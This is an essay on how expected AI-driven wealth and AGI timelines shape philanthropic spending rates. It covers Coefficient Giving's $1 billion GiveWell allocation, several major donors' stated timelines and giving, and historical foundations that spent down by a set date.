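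Coefficient Giving has already spent a large sum because it expects new donors. In December 2025, it promised $175 million for GiveWell to distribute in 2026. It expected this to be a little over a tenth of its giving for the year, according to its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). Seven months later, it raised the amount to $1 billion.

Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says the increase is mainly because staff now expect much more money for global health in the coming years, from both Good Ventures and others. They want to fill the best funding gaps while that is still cheap, and to help grantees grow before the other donors arrive. The increase is a "one-off surge", and staff expect other funders to take over.

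The second reason is progress in AI. If transformative AI arrives safely, it could make the whole world so much richer that people need less aid. Health grants would then do the most good if made before it arrives. Safety grants also have to be made before then, in their case because they are meant to influence how the transition goes. Berger and his co-writer on the announcement disagree about timelines but agree that shorter ones favour faster spending.

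The third reason is that Good Ventures has long wanted to spend faster, and staff at Coefficient Giving became more willing to go along with this once they expected more money.

In explaining the growth in AI grants, Oehlsen reversed the order of the first two reasons, putting AGI timelines before expected money. It makes sense that timelines matter more in the AI programme, but the comparison also shows how much expected money can raise spending without them. Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitment to GiveWell is almost six times what it had planned in December, while its AI safety commitments are on track to reach about three times the 2025 total. A funder's AI safety budget could therefore triple without any change in its AGI forecast.

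Coefficient Giving halved its funding bar to spend so much more on health. In December a grant had to save a year of healthy life for about $50, and since July the limit has been $100. By Coefficient Giving's conversion, the new bar equals 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, where GiveWell's own bar was 6. GiveWell was therefore turning down programmes that Coefficient Giving would have funded, so giving money to GiveWell did more good than spending it on Coefficient Giving's own weaker health grants, and took very little staff time.

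GiveWell had prepared by expanding its research team from 38 people to 79 in two years. It expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025 (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). It had lowered its bar from 8 to 6 earlier in the year. If the extra spending alone explained that drop, η would be about 0.33, meaning returns diminish slowly. The true figure could be higher, because a larger research team also finds more good programmes.

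Slowly diminishing returns make it easy to spend $1 billion well, but they weaken the argument for spending before the new donors arrive. With η = 0.33, a fourfold increase in funding lowers the value of a later dollar by 37%, compared with 75% when η = 1. The argument is stronger in fields where a large gift quickly uses up the best projects, and AI safety may be one of them.

### Why the two reasons are hard to separate

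Good news for AI companies tends to both shorten AGI timelines and raise the companies' share prices. Suppose a $1 billion fund holds AI shares and follows the simple formula with η = 1. An impressive new model then shortens the fund's median AGI forecast from ten years to seven and raises the share price by 50%.

| What changes | Grants in the next year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $69 million |
| Only the timeline | $99 million |
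| Only the share price | $104 million |
| Both | $149 million |

When a funder doubles its grants, an outsider can't tell how much of the increase came from the forecast. The funder may not know either, since few funders set their budgets with a formula.

A funder who owns no AI shares has a similar problem, because good news for AI companies also makes other donors richer. Those donors' timelines affect when they will give. An Anthropic employee who expects AGI in five years may give everything away by 2030, while one who expects it in thirty years may leave the money invested. Existing funders who want to give before the new money arrives therefore need to estimate when other donors expect AGI. Coefficient Giving described future funding and AI progress as separate reasons, but future funding depends partly on AI progress.

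Share prices are still a poor substitute for a timeline forecast. They depend on profits, and AI could be very profitable for decades without becoming AGI. A company's shares can also fall because a rival has built a better model, which might mean that AGI is closer. It is easiest to tell whether a funder is responding to expected wealth or to timelines when only one of them changes. This happens when share prices move because of financing or politics, or when researchers change their forecasts without any effect on the market.

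In 2022, Cotra brought her median AI timeline forward by ten years while Open Philanthropy was losing about half of its assets. Open Philanthropy paused most new AI safety grants and then raised its bar for funding, so the loss of money had a larger effect than the shorter timeline. The collapse of FTX also brought in many more applicants, so even this case does not isolate the effects of money and timelines.

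### Whether a safety funder should own AI shares

Some donors argue for investing in assets that pay off when the problem they care about gets worse, an approach called mission hedging. A funder who worries about rapid AI progress would buy AI shares, because the shares should be worth most when safety work is most urgent.

Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. AI shares double in value if progress is fast and halve if it is slow, while a broad mix of investments grows by 25% either way, so both return 25% on average. But if a dollar of safety grants does 3 units of good under fast progress and 1 under slow progress, a dollar invested in AI shares and then spent on grants does 3.25 units of good on average, compared with 2.5 for a dollar invested in the broad mix.

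This assumes that other donors don't own AI shares too. If fast progress makes them so rich that the field has four times as much money, and η = 1, a dollar under fast progress does only 0.75 units of good. AI shares then do 1 unit of good on average, and the broad mix does 1.09. This second case is closer to reality, because the field's largest expected donors have most of their wealth in OpenAI and Anthropic. A funder who wants to help when other donors can't should probably own fewer AI shares than those donors do.

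Good Ventures can't easily avoid exposure to the AI market. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. This removes a personal conflict of interest, but how much the nonprofit can give still depends on Anthropic's share price. Coefficient Giving wrote in July that much of the funding it expects depends on "some extremely volatile assets", which it did not name.

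The Public Benefit Fund has even more exposure. For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline, the board may add another 2% of the company to the fund. The baseline is reportedly the $83 sale price, so the first increase could come at about $124.50. The fund would then own 7% of a company worth 50% more, and its stake would have grown from about $70 billion to $148 billion. The fund would grow fastest when AI companies are doing well and other AI donors also have the most to give.

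Unlike Anthropic employees who can't sell their shares yet, donors with cash have a choice about this risk. In July, Berger advised these donors to spend faster, partly to cover the period before the employees can give. In effect, the donors pay for grants that the employees might have made if they could sell today. But the employees haven't agreed to fund grants in later years, so donors who spend early because they expect that money have no claim on the employees if they change their minds.

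### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Within months of the GiveWell announcement, a fall in technology shares gave plans that rely on AI wealth their first real test. On 5 November the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). Shares in chip makers lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026).

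Two weeks after the worst day for chip shares, investors paid $83 a share for Anthropic, more than the $70 to $78 the company had been asking and about 41% more than in its last private round. At that price, the founders' pledge was worth over $30 billion more than in October. An existing funder that had cut its grants because chip shares were falling would have underestimated how much Anthropic's donors had to give.

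The listing also showed that a broad market index is a poor guide to one company's share price. On 23 November the Nasdaq rose by about 6%, while Anthropic's shares fell by 1.4%. The shares lost 21% between their first trade and that day's close. This cut the combined value of the three promises by about $70 billion, more than sixty times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

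Some timelines got shorter while share prices were falling. In mid-November, Patel moved his forecast earlier because of AI's progress in mathematics, while investors worried about how companies would pay for data centres and whether the spending would bring enough profit. Funders therefore had a reason to speed up that month if they followed forecasts, but to slow down if they followed the market. Their 2027 budgets should give some evidence of which they follow.

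Even a much larger fall in AI companies' value would not necessarily make early spending a mistake. If the companies lost 80% of their value, donors who still gave 10% a year would give $8 billion annually, about eight times what Coefficient Giving directed to all its causes in 2025. If they gave 1%, they would give only $0.8 billion, and the early spending would have prepared charities for money that never came. Existing funders therefore need to know whether the new donors will give, and they can't learn that from share prices.

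Halving the bar for health grants suggests that Coefficient Giving is fairly confident the new donors will arrive. Suppose its bar would fall to a quarter of the December level once they arrive and return to the December level if they never do. The weakest grants it now makes do half as much good per dollar as its weakest grants did in December. Ignoring about a year of investment returns, making them now is better than saving the money only if the chance that the donors arrive is above two thirds. For grants three quarters as good as the December bar, the chance only has to be above one third. The real thresholds are somewhat lower, because spending now also helps charities grow.

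Coefficient Giving says it is "quite possible" that the money won't arrive. If it doesn't, Good Ventures will have spent an extra $825 million, or 4% to 8% of a fortune of $10 billion to $20 billion, on health programmes somewhat less cost-effective than those it could have funded later. Good Ventures can afford that loss. GiveWell and its grantees would have more trouble, because they would have to shrink or find another donor of the same size. Anthropic's staff can sell their shares in spring 2027, and what they do then will be the first sign of whether such a donor is coming.

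## What large donors say about AGI dates and their own giving

Large donors' public statements offer some evidence of whether AGI forecasts affect how fast they give. A clear statement would cover when the donor expects AGI, when they intend to finish giving their money away, and how much they have given so far. Most donors are precise only about how much they have given.

### Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna

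Moskovitz called himself "pretty much a short timelines person" in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety* (late 2025). Later in the interview he said more cautiously that his timelines were "inclusive of short timelines", which made it worth acting, but that he didn't know what would happen. This later statement is compatible with a median AGI forecast decades away.

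His view has changed a lot. When he first invested in AI in 2012, he thought AI risk was science fiction. Around the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, he doubted that such models would ever scale, because they couldn't do mathematics. He later reviewed his predictions and found he had been "totally wrong".

AI was also one of his reasons for stepping down in 2025 as chief executive of Asana, the software company he had led for 13 years. He found managing people exhausting, and he lacked the time to pursue his disagreements with Open Philanthropy's grantmakers.

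Tuna took longer to feel that AI was urgent. She told Stanford PACS that her heart had been in global health for most of her time in philanthropy. Watching AI progress and trusting the colleagues closest to it changed her mind. When asked what success would look like in five to ten years, she said she hoped the couple's giving would have helped the world through transformative AI. This suggests she thinks transformative AI could arrive by then, although she named no date. She also regrets acting slowly on lead poisoning, and says she and her colleagues regularly remind themselves to "move faster to spend down our resources".

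Moskovitz and Tuna had about $20 billion in 2025, half of it already in their foundation, according to Coacci in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*. They had also given away more than $5 billion, about a fifth of the roughly $25 billion total. Moskovitz was 41 and Tuna 40, so "within our lifetimes" could mean forty years or more. Spending $20 billion evenly over forty years, at a 5% return, would take about $1.2 billion a year, compared with the $600 million to $800 million they gave in 2025.

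Their pace in 2026 looks much faster. Coefficient Giving has promised $1 billion to GiveWell and expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety. If the couple provide $2 billion of this and keep giving that much every year, their money will last about fourteen years, until Moskovitz is in his mid-fifties. That is a 10% spending rate, the same rate that the simple spending formula with η = 1 gives for a median AGI date seven years away. But the GiveWell money is a one-off increase, other donors may pay for part of the total, and some of the grants will cover several years.

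### Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn committed to giving, each year from 2020 to 2024, 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the Ethereum network's cryptocurrency. The lowest price in 2021 was $718.11, which set the pledge at $14.4 million, and he gave $22 million, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*. In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, which set the pledge at $42 million, and he gave $51 million, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025).

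His pledge almost tripled in three years because the price of ether rose, so the increase was not a sign of shorter timelines. Timelines may have influenced how much he gave above the minimum.

A reader asked Tallinn in 2025 whether he had a plan, based on his AGI timelines, for giving away the rest of his money. Tallinn answered that he had none because his timelines were "quite uncertain". He added that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, "it's not obvious at all what to spend it on".

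The shortage of good projects was a stronger reason in 2025 than it is now. Coefficient Giving has since found AI safety projects worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the organisations it funds are expanding. Tallinn may not think those projects are good enough, or he may prefer to leave them to Coefficient Giving.

Tallinn now sounds more urgent. In December 2026 he told the BBC that the training of new AI models "needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that he thinks humanity could die out in the coming years if AI escapes human control. This is a warning about a possibility rather than a median forecast, but it makes little sense unless he thinks very powerful AI has a good chance of arriving soon.

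He also has far more money than when he made his pledge. An early investment in Anthropic made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* that his stake is reportedly worth about $18 billion. His 2024 grants equal 0.3% of that. For a donor with $18 billion and a five-year median, the simple formula gives $2.5 billion a year, more than twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Tallinn could not have given nearly that much in 2024, when the stake was worth much less and Anthropic was still private. Most Anthropic shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the November listing to sell, so his giving in 2027 will be more informative.

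Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, also gives from a fortune in ether. He has set aside 16,384 ether, worth about $45 million at the time, for privacy tools, open hardware and verified software, according to BitDegree's *Vitalik Pledges $45 Million in ETH to Boost Privacy and Open Tech*. He plans to distribute it over several years and, in the meantime, to earn rewards on the remainder by staking it (locking up coins to help run the network). Because he fixed the number of coins, the recipients bear the risk that the price falls. The plan also coincides with a period of austerity at the Ethereum Foundation, so the foundation's budget may have influenced it more than any AGI forecast did.

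### Dario Amodei and Anthropic's other founders

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given the most specific dates. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be only one or two years away but could also be "considerably further out". By powerful AI he means something like a country of 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a more confident passage, in which he says that if AI keeps improving exponentially, it will overtake people at nearly every task within a few years at most. He says this continued improvement is not certain.

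Amodei announced the founders' 80% pledge in the same essay. He was worried about inequality and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Fortune, 2026). He also criticised rich people in the technology industry who dismiss philanthropy as fraudulent or useless, calling their attitude "cynical and nihilistic" (NDTV, *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*). He did not present the pledge as a response to a short timeline.

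The founders' fortunes are much larger since then. In January each of the seven was worth about $3.7 billion. Lake (2026) reports in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* that Clark, one of the seven, was worth $23.3 billion after the listing.

Pollard reports that the US Treasury secretary said at least one founder would soon donate to a government savings programme for children. According to Canelakes, Anthropic itself has promised $50 million to charities around San Francisco, $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits. The founders' personal promise is separate from these gifts.

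Amodei's shortest forecast would put powerful AI between January 2027 and January 2028. The founders may not be able to sell many of their shares until November 2027, so powerful AI could arrive before most of the pledged money reaches a charity. That would be a serious problem if the money were for safety research, but it matters less for reducing inequality, because AI would cause much of the inequality and people might need the money most after powerful AI had arrived. A donor who wants to reduce inequality can therefore expect AGI within two years and still see no need to give quickly.

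### Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise

Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise, a Boston couple well known among effective altruists, have publicly connected their giving to AI timelines. They had given away half of their income every year since 2014, but in 2025 they drew on their savings and gave 81%.

Kaufman said transformative AI was coming very quickly and that the couple saw a "critical window" for preventing it from being disastrous. He also expected people who had grown rich from AI to start giving soon, and thought that money spent now could prepare organisations to use those gifts. Oehlsen gives the same two reasons for Coefficient Giving's larger AI budget, but Kaufman says the critical window is the more important reason for the couple.

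He put the chance that the world would change substantially by 2028 at about 55%, mainly because of AI. He also gave a 10% chance that things would go so badly that he would not be alive to write a follow-up. He considered three broad futures, and the couple's savings would improve their own lives in only one of them, where the world stays fairly normal. He thought that future was becoming unlikely.

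Kaufman and Wise have to choose between donating and saving for their own retirement, so a short timeline makes saving less attractive. Most very rich donors already have more than enough to live on, and choose instead between making grants now and making them later. A short timeline could therefore persuade a family to give more without persuading a foundation to speed up.

Their example also shows that the share of income donated can be misleading. In the year they gave away 81% of their income, their net worth rose by 18% after inflation because the stocks in their retirement accounts did well. They had also given more in some earlier years. Kaufman left a large technology company in 2022 for a nonprofit, where he is building a system to detect engineered pandemics early.

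Kaufman now thinks his household should stop paying into their retirement accounts and donate that money as well. They could afford to be wrong about AI, because after paying off their house they would still have about $1 million and could count on roughly $100,000 a year, including rent from parts of the house.

### Whether shorter timelines go with faster giving

| Donors | When they expect AGI | When they plan to give | Given or promised |
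|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Possibly soon, but Moskovitz is unsure | Within their lifetimes, faster if they can | More than $5 billion given |
| Tallinn | Uncertain, with extinction possible within years | No end date | $51 million given in 2024 |
| Anthropic's founders | Amodei: one or two years from January 2026, or much later | Undecided | 80% of their equity promised |
| Buterin | | Over several years | About $45 million set aside |
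| Kaufman and Wise | Very soon | Drawing down savings now | 81% of income given in 2025 |

Buterin's pledge was for privacy and open technology, so it came with no AGI date.

Among the billionaire donors, those who sound most certain that AGI is near have not given the largest share of their wealth. Moskovitz and Tuna gave 3% to 4% of theirs in 2025. Tallinn's 2024 grants were 0.3% of what his Anthropic stake is now worth, and Anthropic's founders can't yet sell most of their shares. The people who expect AGI soonest often work at AI companies or invested in them early, so much of their wealth is new and hard to sell. This could hide any effect that timelines have on how fast donors give.

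Comparing each donor with their own past avoids some of this problem. Tallinn gave more than twice as much in 2024 as in 2021. Moskovitz and Tuna appear to be giving more as AI seems more urgent to them, and Kaufman and Wise appear to have done the same in 2025, at least as a share of income. These increases are consistent with a response to shorter timelines. But rising asset prices made all of these donors richer over the same years, and only Kaufman and Wise explicitly name the AI window as their main reason. Their public giving record attracts attention because it is unusual, so it is weak evidence of how often other donors react the same way.

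Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects the sense of danger and promise around AI to make AI donors act more urgently than earlier donors did. But he told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Adam Nash, whose company Daffy runs donor-advised funds, says that people who work in AI are already giving. Nash is well placed to know, but Daffy earns money from such donors, and a gift to a donor-advised fund may not reach a charity for years.

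### What else sets a donor's horizon

When donors promise to give everything away before they die, their age strongly affects how fast they need to give, even if their AGI forecasts are identical. With a 5% return, a donor who expects to live another 45 years can keep that promise by giving 5.6% of the original fortune each year. One who expects to live another 15 years needs to give 9.6%.

A fortune in a single company can also disappear before its owner gives it away. Two months before FTX collapsed, its foundation had given away about 1% of Sam Bankman-Fried's estimated $17 billion. In the simple formula with η = 1, a 5% yearly chance of losing the whole fortune raises the best spending rate by five percentage points, from 6.9% to 11.9% for a ten-year median. A donor who can sell and diversify can remove most of that risk, which leaves less reason to spend quickly.

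Founders often keep their shares to control their company, but Anthropic's founders don't need most of theirs for that. They will jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, and each founder keeps a say in how those votes are cast as long as they hold at least 2% of the shares they had at the listing. As Sataua explains, a founder could therefore give away 98% of those shares without losing that say.

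Tax rules tend to affect when donors give up their money more than when charities receive it, as with donor-advised funds. Donors' choices also depend on things other than tax. For a while Kaufman took a lower salary instead of donating, but he stopped because he wanted more freedom to choose where the money went. He and Wise have recently favoured political donations, which aren't tax-deductible in the US.

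Some donors also want to see what their money achieves. Tuna hopes to see malaria and tuberculosis close to elimination within ten years, which is a reason to give quickly whatever happens in AI. But donors have limited time. While Moskovitz ran Asana, he had the money to fund AI safety but didn't have time to argue with the people spending it.

### Donors who gain when people believe AGI is near

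Several of these donors own shares in AI companies, which are worth more if investors expect powerful AI soon. That gives listeners a reason to look for evidence beyond the donors' forecasts, though it doesn't make those forecasts insincere.

A sympathetic reader of Amodei's essay would point out that he asked people who profit from AI to "be willing to give away both their wealth and their power", as quoted on the blog *soup of numbers and operations*. He also warned of mass unemployment and biological weapons, risks that a company would not normally advertise. In this reading, he founded an AI company because he already believed that powerful AI was coming, and the profits were a result of acting on that belief.

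A sceptic would answer that investors can also take the warnings as a sign of how powerful the product will be. The pledge has not cost the founders much so far, since they can revoke it and have set no date. Even if they honour it, they will still have 20% of their shares, which were worth about $30 billion at the 23 November price. That averages over $4 billion per founder, more than each one's total wealth when Amodei announced the pledge.

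Both readings may be partly right, because people who believe AGI is near are more likely to start AI companies and then have a reason to keep saying so. Amodei would probably make a similar forecast in either case, so a funder can learn more from the evidence he cites than from the forecast itself. For example, he cites a measurement that other people can check and repeat. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, found that one of Anthropic's models succeeded 50% of the time on tasks that take people about four hours.

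Tallinn's position is different, because a halt to training would probably make his Anthropic shares less valuable. Since he is arguing against his own financial interest, there is more reason to believe he means it. A skeptic could reply that he would let companies keep selling their existing models, which might protect Anthropic from competitors, but the halt would also prevent the growth that investors are paying for.

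Moskovitz told Stratechery that he is an observer on Anthropic's board, and that he has not resolved the tension between funding safety and being involved with companies that build dangerous capabilities. The $500 million Anthropic stake that he and his wife held now belongs to a nonprofit, so it can no longer add to their private fortune. He is also still chairman of Asana, which he co-founded and which sells AI tools for work that people still supervise. Asana does best if AI becomes very useful but still needs people to check its work, so his belief in short timelines does not obviously help the company.

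## Foundations outside AI that set a closing date

Moskovitz and Tuna plan to give everything away in their lifetimes, and other donors have done something similar for a century. *A Date Certain* (Loh and Buteau, 2017) reports that about one in ten larger foundations plan to close. Most foundations that close leave no public record (Stone, 2005, *Alternatives to Perpetuity*), so the best-known cases are mostly large foundations that wanted people to know what they had done.

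### The Julius Rosenwald Fund

Julius Rosenwald, president of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, set up his fund in 1917. He later told its trustees to spend all the money within 25 years of his death. In a letter quoted in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Crusade*, he argued that organisations that go on indefinitely almost always become bureaucratic, and that "coming generations can be relied upon to provide for their own needs".

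The Julius Rosenwald Fund closed on 30 June 1948, nine years before its 1957 deadline. It had given away about $22.5 million, including more than $10 million for the education of Black Americans, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Julius Rosenwald Fund Ends June 30* (1948). An earlier report by the agency had put spending at $16.6 million, with about $4 million left. The trustees could have made that remaining fifth last until 1957.

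The fund also gave fellowships to nearly 600 Black artists, writers and scholars. Philanthropy Roundtable notes that Ralph Ellison wrote *Invisible Man* on one of them. The record is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the deadline contributed.

### The Aaron Diamond Foundation

Aaron Diamond, a New York property developer, and his wife, Irene, decided in 1984 to limit their foundation to ten years. Nash (2006) reports in *The Aaron Diamond Foundation* that they hoped to achieve as much as possible in a short time. They planned to spend the money in New York City, with 40% going to medical research, 40% to minority education and 20% to culture. Aaron died a few weeks later and left the foundation half of an estate worth nearly $380 million.

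Some of the other directors wanted to ignore the limit and told Vincent McGee, who later ran the foundation, that "of course we're not going to pay attention to that". Irene Diamond spent nearly $20 million of her own money on lawyers and payoffs to end the dispute. In 1986 a new board set the closing date at 31 December 1996.

The couple had not planned to focus on AIDS. The first medical grants reflected Irene Diamond's interests, including the heart disease that had killed her husband. In 1986 AIDS research received $375,000, about a third of the medical budget. Then Alfred Gellhorn, a doctor who advised the foundation one day a week, pointed out that the government and other donors already funded much research on heart disease and cancer but very little on AIDS.

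In October 1987, New York's health commissioner asked the Aaron Diamond Foundation to bring together ten to fifteen other funders to pay for an AIDS laboratory. Irene Diamond's first reaction was that this would "take forever". The Aaron Diamond AIDS Research Center opened in 1991, so even an impatient funder needed about four years to turn the proposal into a working laboratory.

Overall spending also started slowly. The foundation had about $150 million when it began looking for grantees in 1986, according to Duke University's Center for Strategic Philanthropy and Civil Society. It gave away $3.1 million that year and $8.9 million the next. By the time it closed, it had given about $220 million, so it must have averaged about $23 million a year over its last nine years. Nearly $50 million of the total went to AIDS research.

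According to Philanthropy Roundtable, the center never had more than about 75 researchers, but they did important work on how HIV evades the immune system and championed the drug combinations that can suppress the virus to undetectable levels. McGee told Stone that the results would have come later without large sums of money. He is not a neutral judge, and other laboratories were working on the same disease, so nobody can say exactly how much time the money saved.

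The Aaron Diamond Foundation reduced its general grants gradually and offered matching grants to organisations that found new donors. Its staff called other funders on behalf of small community groups. The AIDS center became affiliated with Rockefeller University in 1996 and received $23 million for vaccine research in 2006 (Gates Foundation, *The Aaron Diamond AIDS Research Center*, 2006). Irene Diamond kept giving after the foundation closed.

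### The John M. Olin Foundation

John M. Olin, a munitions and chemicals manufacturer, worried about who would control his money after his death. Other conservative donors had set up foundations that later became more liberal. According to *‘National Review’: Sunset for Olin Fund* (Sommerfeld, 2001), Olin told his staff and trustees that he didn't want his foundation to last forever, but he wrote no formal closing clause. He died in 1982, and the foundation closed in 2005.

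Stone puts the foundation's peak assets at $400 million, but Philanthropy Roundtable's *How spend-down can work for ideological giving* says they never exceeded $150 million. The larger figure is probably the total the foundation gave away, since Stone also reports nearly $400 million in grants over 25 years. The foundation raised its payout to 20% a year, or about $20 million, which fits the smaller figure.

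Most of the foundation's money went to conservative think tanks, university programmes in law and economics, and fellowships for young scholars. Near the end, it made multi-year grants of up to $10 million and required some grantees to raise matching money. It also set up a trust to keep funding grantees who needed longer to find other donors. James Piereson, the foundation's director, still expected young scholars who relied on its fellowships to suffer.

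The journalist John J. Miller, who wrote a history of the foundation, concluded that it would have had less influence without a closing date. *Money at Work*, the Washington Examiner's review of his book, adds that the foundation left a lot of unfinished business. A Manhattan Institute author argues in The Chronicle of Philanthropy that so many conservative foundations have chosen to spend everything that the right will probably have less money than the left in the long run. AI safety could have a similar problem if every funder who expects AGI soon spends out and AGI comes late.

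### Atlantic Philanthropies

The entrepreneur Charles Feeney set up Atlantic Philanthropies in 1982. He thought wealthy people should give their money away while they were alive. The foundation granted $8 billion over 35 years. In 2002 it decided to finish making grants in about fifteen years. It planned to increase giving gradually, keep it level for roughly a decade and then wind down over three or four years (The Atlantic Philanthropies, 2015).

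The Atlantic Philanthropies' closing date had little effect for nearly a decade. In *2020 Hindsights* (2018), the foundation admits that until 2011 it sometimes acted as if it would exist forever. It had four chief executives between 2002 and 2011, each with different ideas, and hired too many people. It did not adopt principles for its final work until 2011, about five years before its last grants.

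According to The Atlantic Philanthropies' *Lessons Learned*, the foundation cut its staff from more than 120 full-time employees to 56 by the end of 2014. Programme staff left first, so in late 2015 the foundation created a new team to monitor their grants. It soon hired more staff to run its final programmes and publish what it had learned. Meanwhile, strong investment returns had given it more money to spend.

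In 2015, the year before its grants ended, the Atlantic Philanthropies made its largest commitment, promising nearly $700 million, or about 9% of its lifetime giving, to a network of fellowship programmes called the Atlantic Fellows. The staff launched the six programmes one at a time to learn from the early ones. The money was meant to last ten to twenty years, after which the programmes would have to raise their own, according to The NonProfit Times' *Atlantic Adds to Fellows Program In Final Year*.

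The Atlantic Philanthropies thinks it left some fields too abruptly, including higher education in the United States and Vietnam. When it announced a last series of grants in 2014, some former grantees mistakenly assumed they could apply. By then many grantees had found other donors or made do with less. Others were struggling, and a few had to merge, according to Atlantic's *A Foundation Confronts Its Final Priorities*. Long projects that Atlantic had funded alone or as the main donor were among the worst affected.

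Work went better when its goal could be achieved before the foundation closed. Atlantic knew it would close before the United States abolished the death penalty, so it supported groups working to reduce death sentences and executions in individual states. Atlantic based its list of lessons on interviews with its own current and former staff and board members, not with grantees, who might have been harsher.

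### The Gates Foundation

In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would close on 31 December 2045. It had originally planned to spend all its money within 50 years of the deaths of its trustees, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and later within 20 years of Gates's own death. Gates wrote that there were too many urgent problems for him to hold on to money that could help people, and that he was determined not to die rich.

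The Gates Foundation plans to spend $200 billion over its last twenty years, about twice what it gave in its first 25. It had $76.9 billion in assets in 2023, according to The NonProfit Times' *Gates Foundation To Sunset, Close in 20 Years*. Bill Gates promised to add 99% of his remaining fortune, worth about $107 billion, according to The Boston Globe's *Bill Gates pledges his remaining fortune to the Gates Foundation*.

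That is about $184 billion in total. If the foundation had all of it now and earned 5% a year, it could give away $10 billion a year and still have about $158 billion at the end of 2045. To spend it all by then, it would have to give nearly $15 billion a year. The $200 billion plan leaves a lot of room for inflation and bad markets. If markets do well, the foundation will need to raise its grants early or make very large ones at the end.

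It is too soon to know how well the closure will go. The foundation has about 2,100 employees and more than 11,700 grantees, and it spends more than any other philanthropy in the United States, so replacing it will be much harder than replacing the Olin Foundation.

### What happens as the date approaches

A foundation with ten years to spend its money can work at full strength for only about five of them, Bill Roberts told Stone. Roberts ran the Beldon Fund, which had a decade to spend $100 million on environmental causes. He said a foundation needs about three years to learn what it is doing and two to wind down. Beldon started with seven programme areas and later cut them to three. Piereson agreed that ten years was too short for a new foundation. Olin had been active for almost twenty years before it set its final date, so it could spend its last money on programmes it knew worked.

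Even a small fund can find it hard to spend quickly. The Fund for Democratic Communities in Greensboro, North Carolina, which had $7 million left in 2016, made a ten-year spending plan around 2010 and missed its target in each of the next four years. Its directors told Loh and Buteau that they needed more time to develop ideas and build relationships with partners. A fund can also overcorrect. Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Insider's Guide to Spend Down*, an account from inside the Olin Foundation, warns of the temptation "to focus simply on spending the money rather than on spending it well".

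A deadline can make some projects possible, though. In 1991 the Whitaker Foundation had $350 million and wanted to turn biomedical engineering into an established academic field. Creating one university department cost several million dollars, which would have used up much of the foundation's annual budget at a 5% payout. The board decided to spend everything over 14 years, and the foundation helped create 29 departments. The number of departments nationwide rose from 42 in 1992 to more than 100. The foundation wasn't responsible for all of that growth, since the field had been about to grow anyway, but it could pay for several departments at once only because it was spending down its endowment.

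Unlike Atlantic, none of the seven foundations Stone studied found it hard to keep staff. The AVI CHAI Foundation lets eligible employees who stay until its last day collect their pensions immediately, while those who leave earlier must wait until 65. No eligible employee had left when Loh and Buteau wrote about it, although the foundation's North American director worried that the scheme discouraged people from taking an ideal job elsewhere.

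Grantees need clear notice that a funder is closing, and even clear notice may not be enough. The Girl's Best Friend Foundation in Chicago told its grantees years ahead that their main grants would fall by 15% in 2007 and 30% in 2008. Arabella Advisors' *Before Sunset* (2022) describes how the Quixote Foundation let organisations decide when to receive their last grant during its final five years. But when a family foundation in Washington began giving away more than $1 billion over ten years, grantees heard that it was closing and missed "the 10 years part", according to *Nearing the End of a 10-Year Sunset*.

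Stone warns that a large final grant can also cause trouble, because other funders may decide the recipient has enough money and give elsewhere just when it needs to replace its main donor.

### Whether a closing date improves results

Little good evidence exists on whether time-limited foundations achieve more than permanent ones. Francie Ostrower, who studies philanthropy, surveyed 850 foundations and found it difficult to tell the two kinds apart, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2016). That suggests a closing date alone changes little about how a foundation works, which is consistent with Atlantic's first nine years. But a survey can't show which foundations' grants did more good.

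Loh and Buteau interviewed the leaders of eleven time-limited foundations. Several said having a closing date made them more focused, but the study did not include permanent foundations for comparison. It also cites a 2016 survey in which foundation chief executives ranked spending down 23rd out of 24 ways to increase their impact. Many of them presumably ran permanent foundations and so had reasons to be sceptical. The S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation, which paid for the study while planning its own closure, has called for rigorous comparisons that include grantees' views, writing that such research "could add enormous value".

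### Effective, finished and small

In the Asterisk discussion with Berger, Reich said that for about fifteen years wealthy people, particularly in Silicon Valley, have told him they want to give very effectively, spend the money in their lifetimes, and employ few people. He thinks donors can usually have only two of the three.

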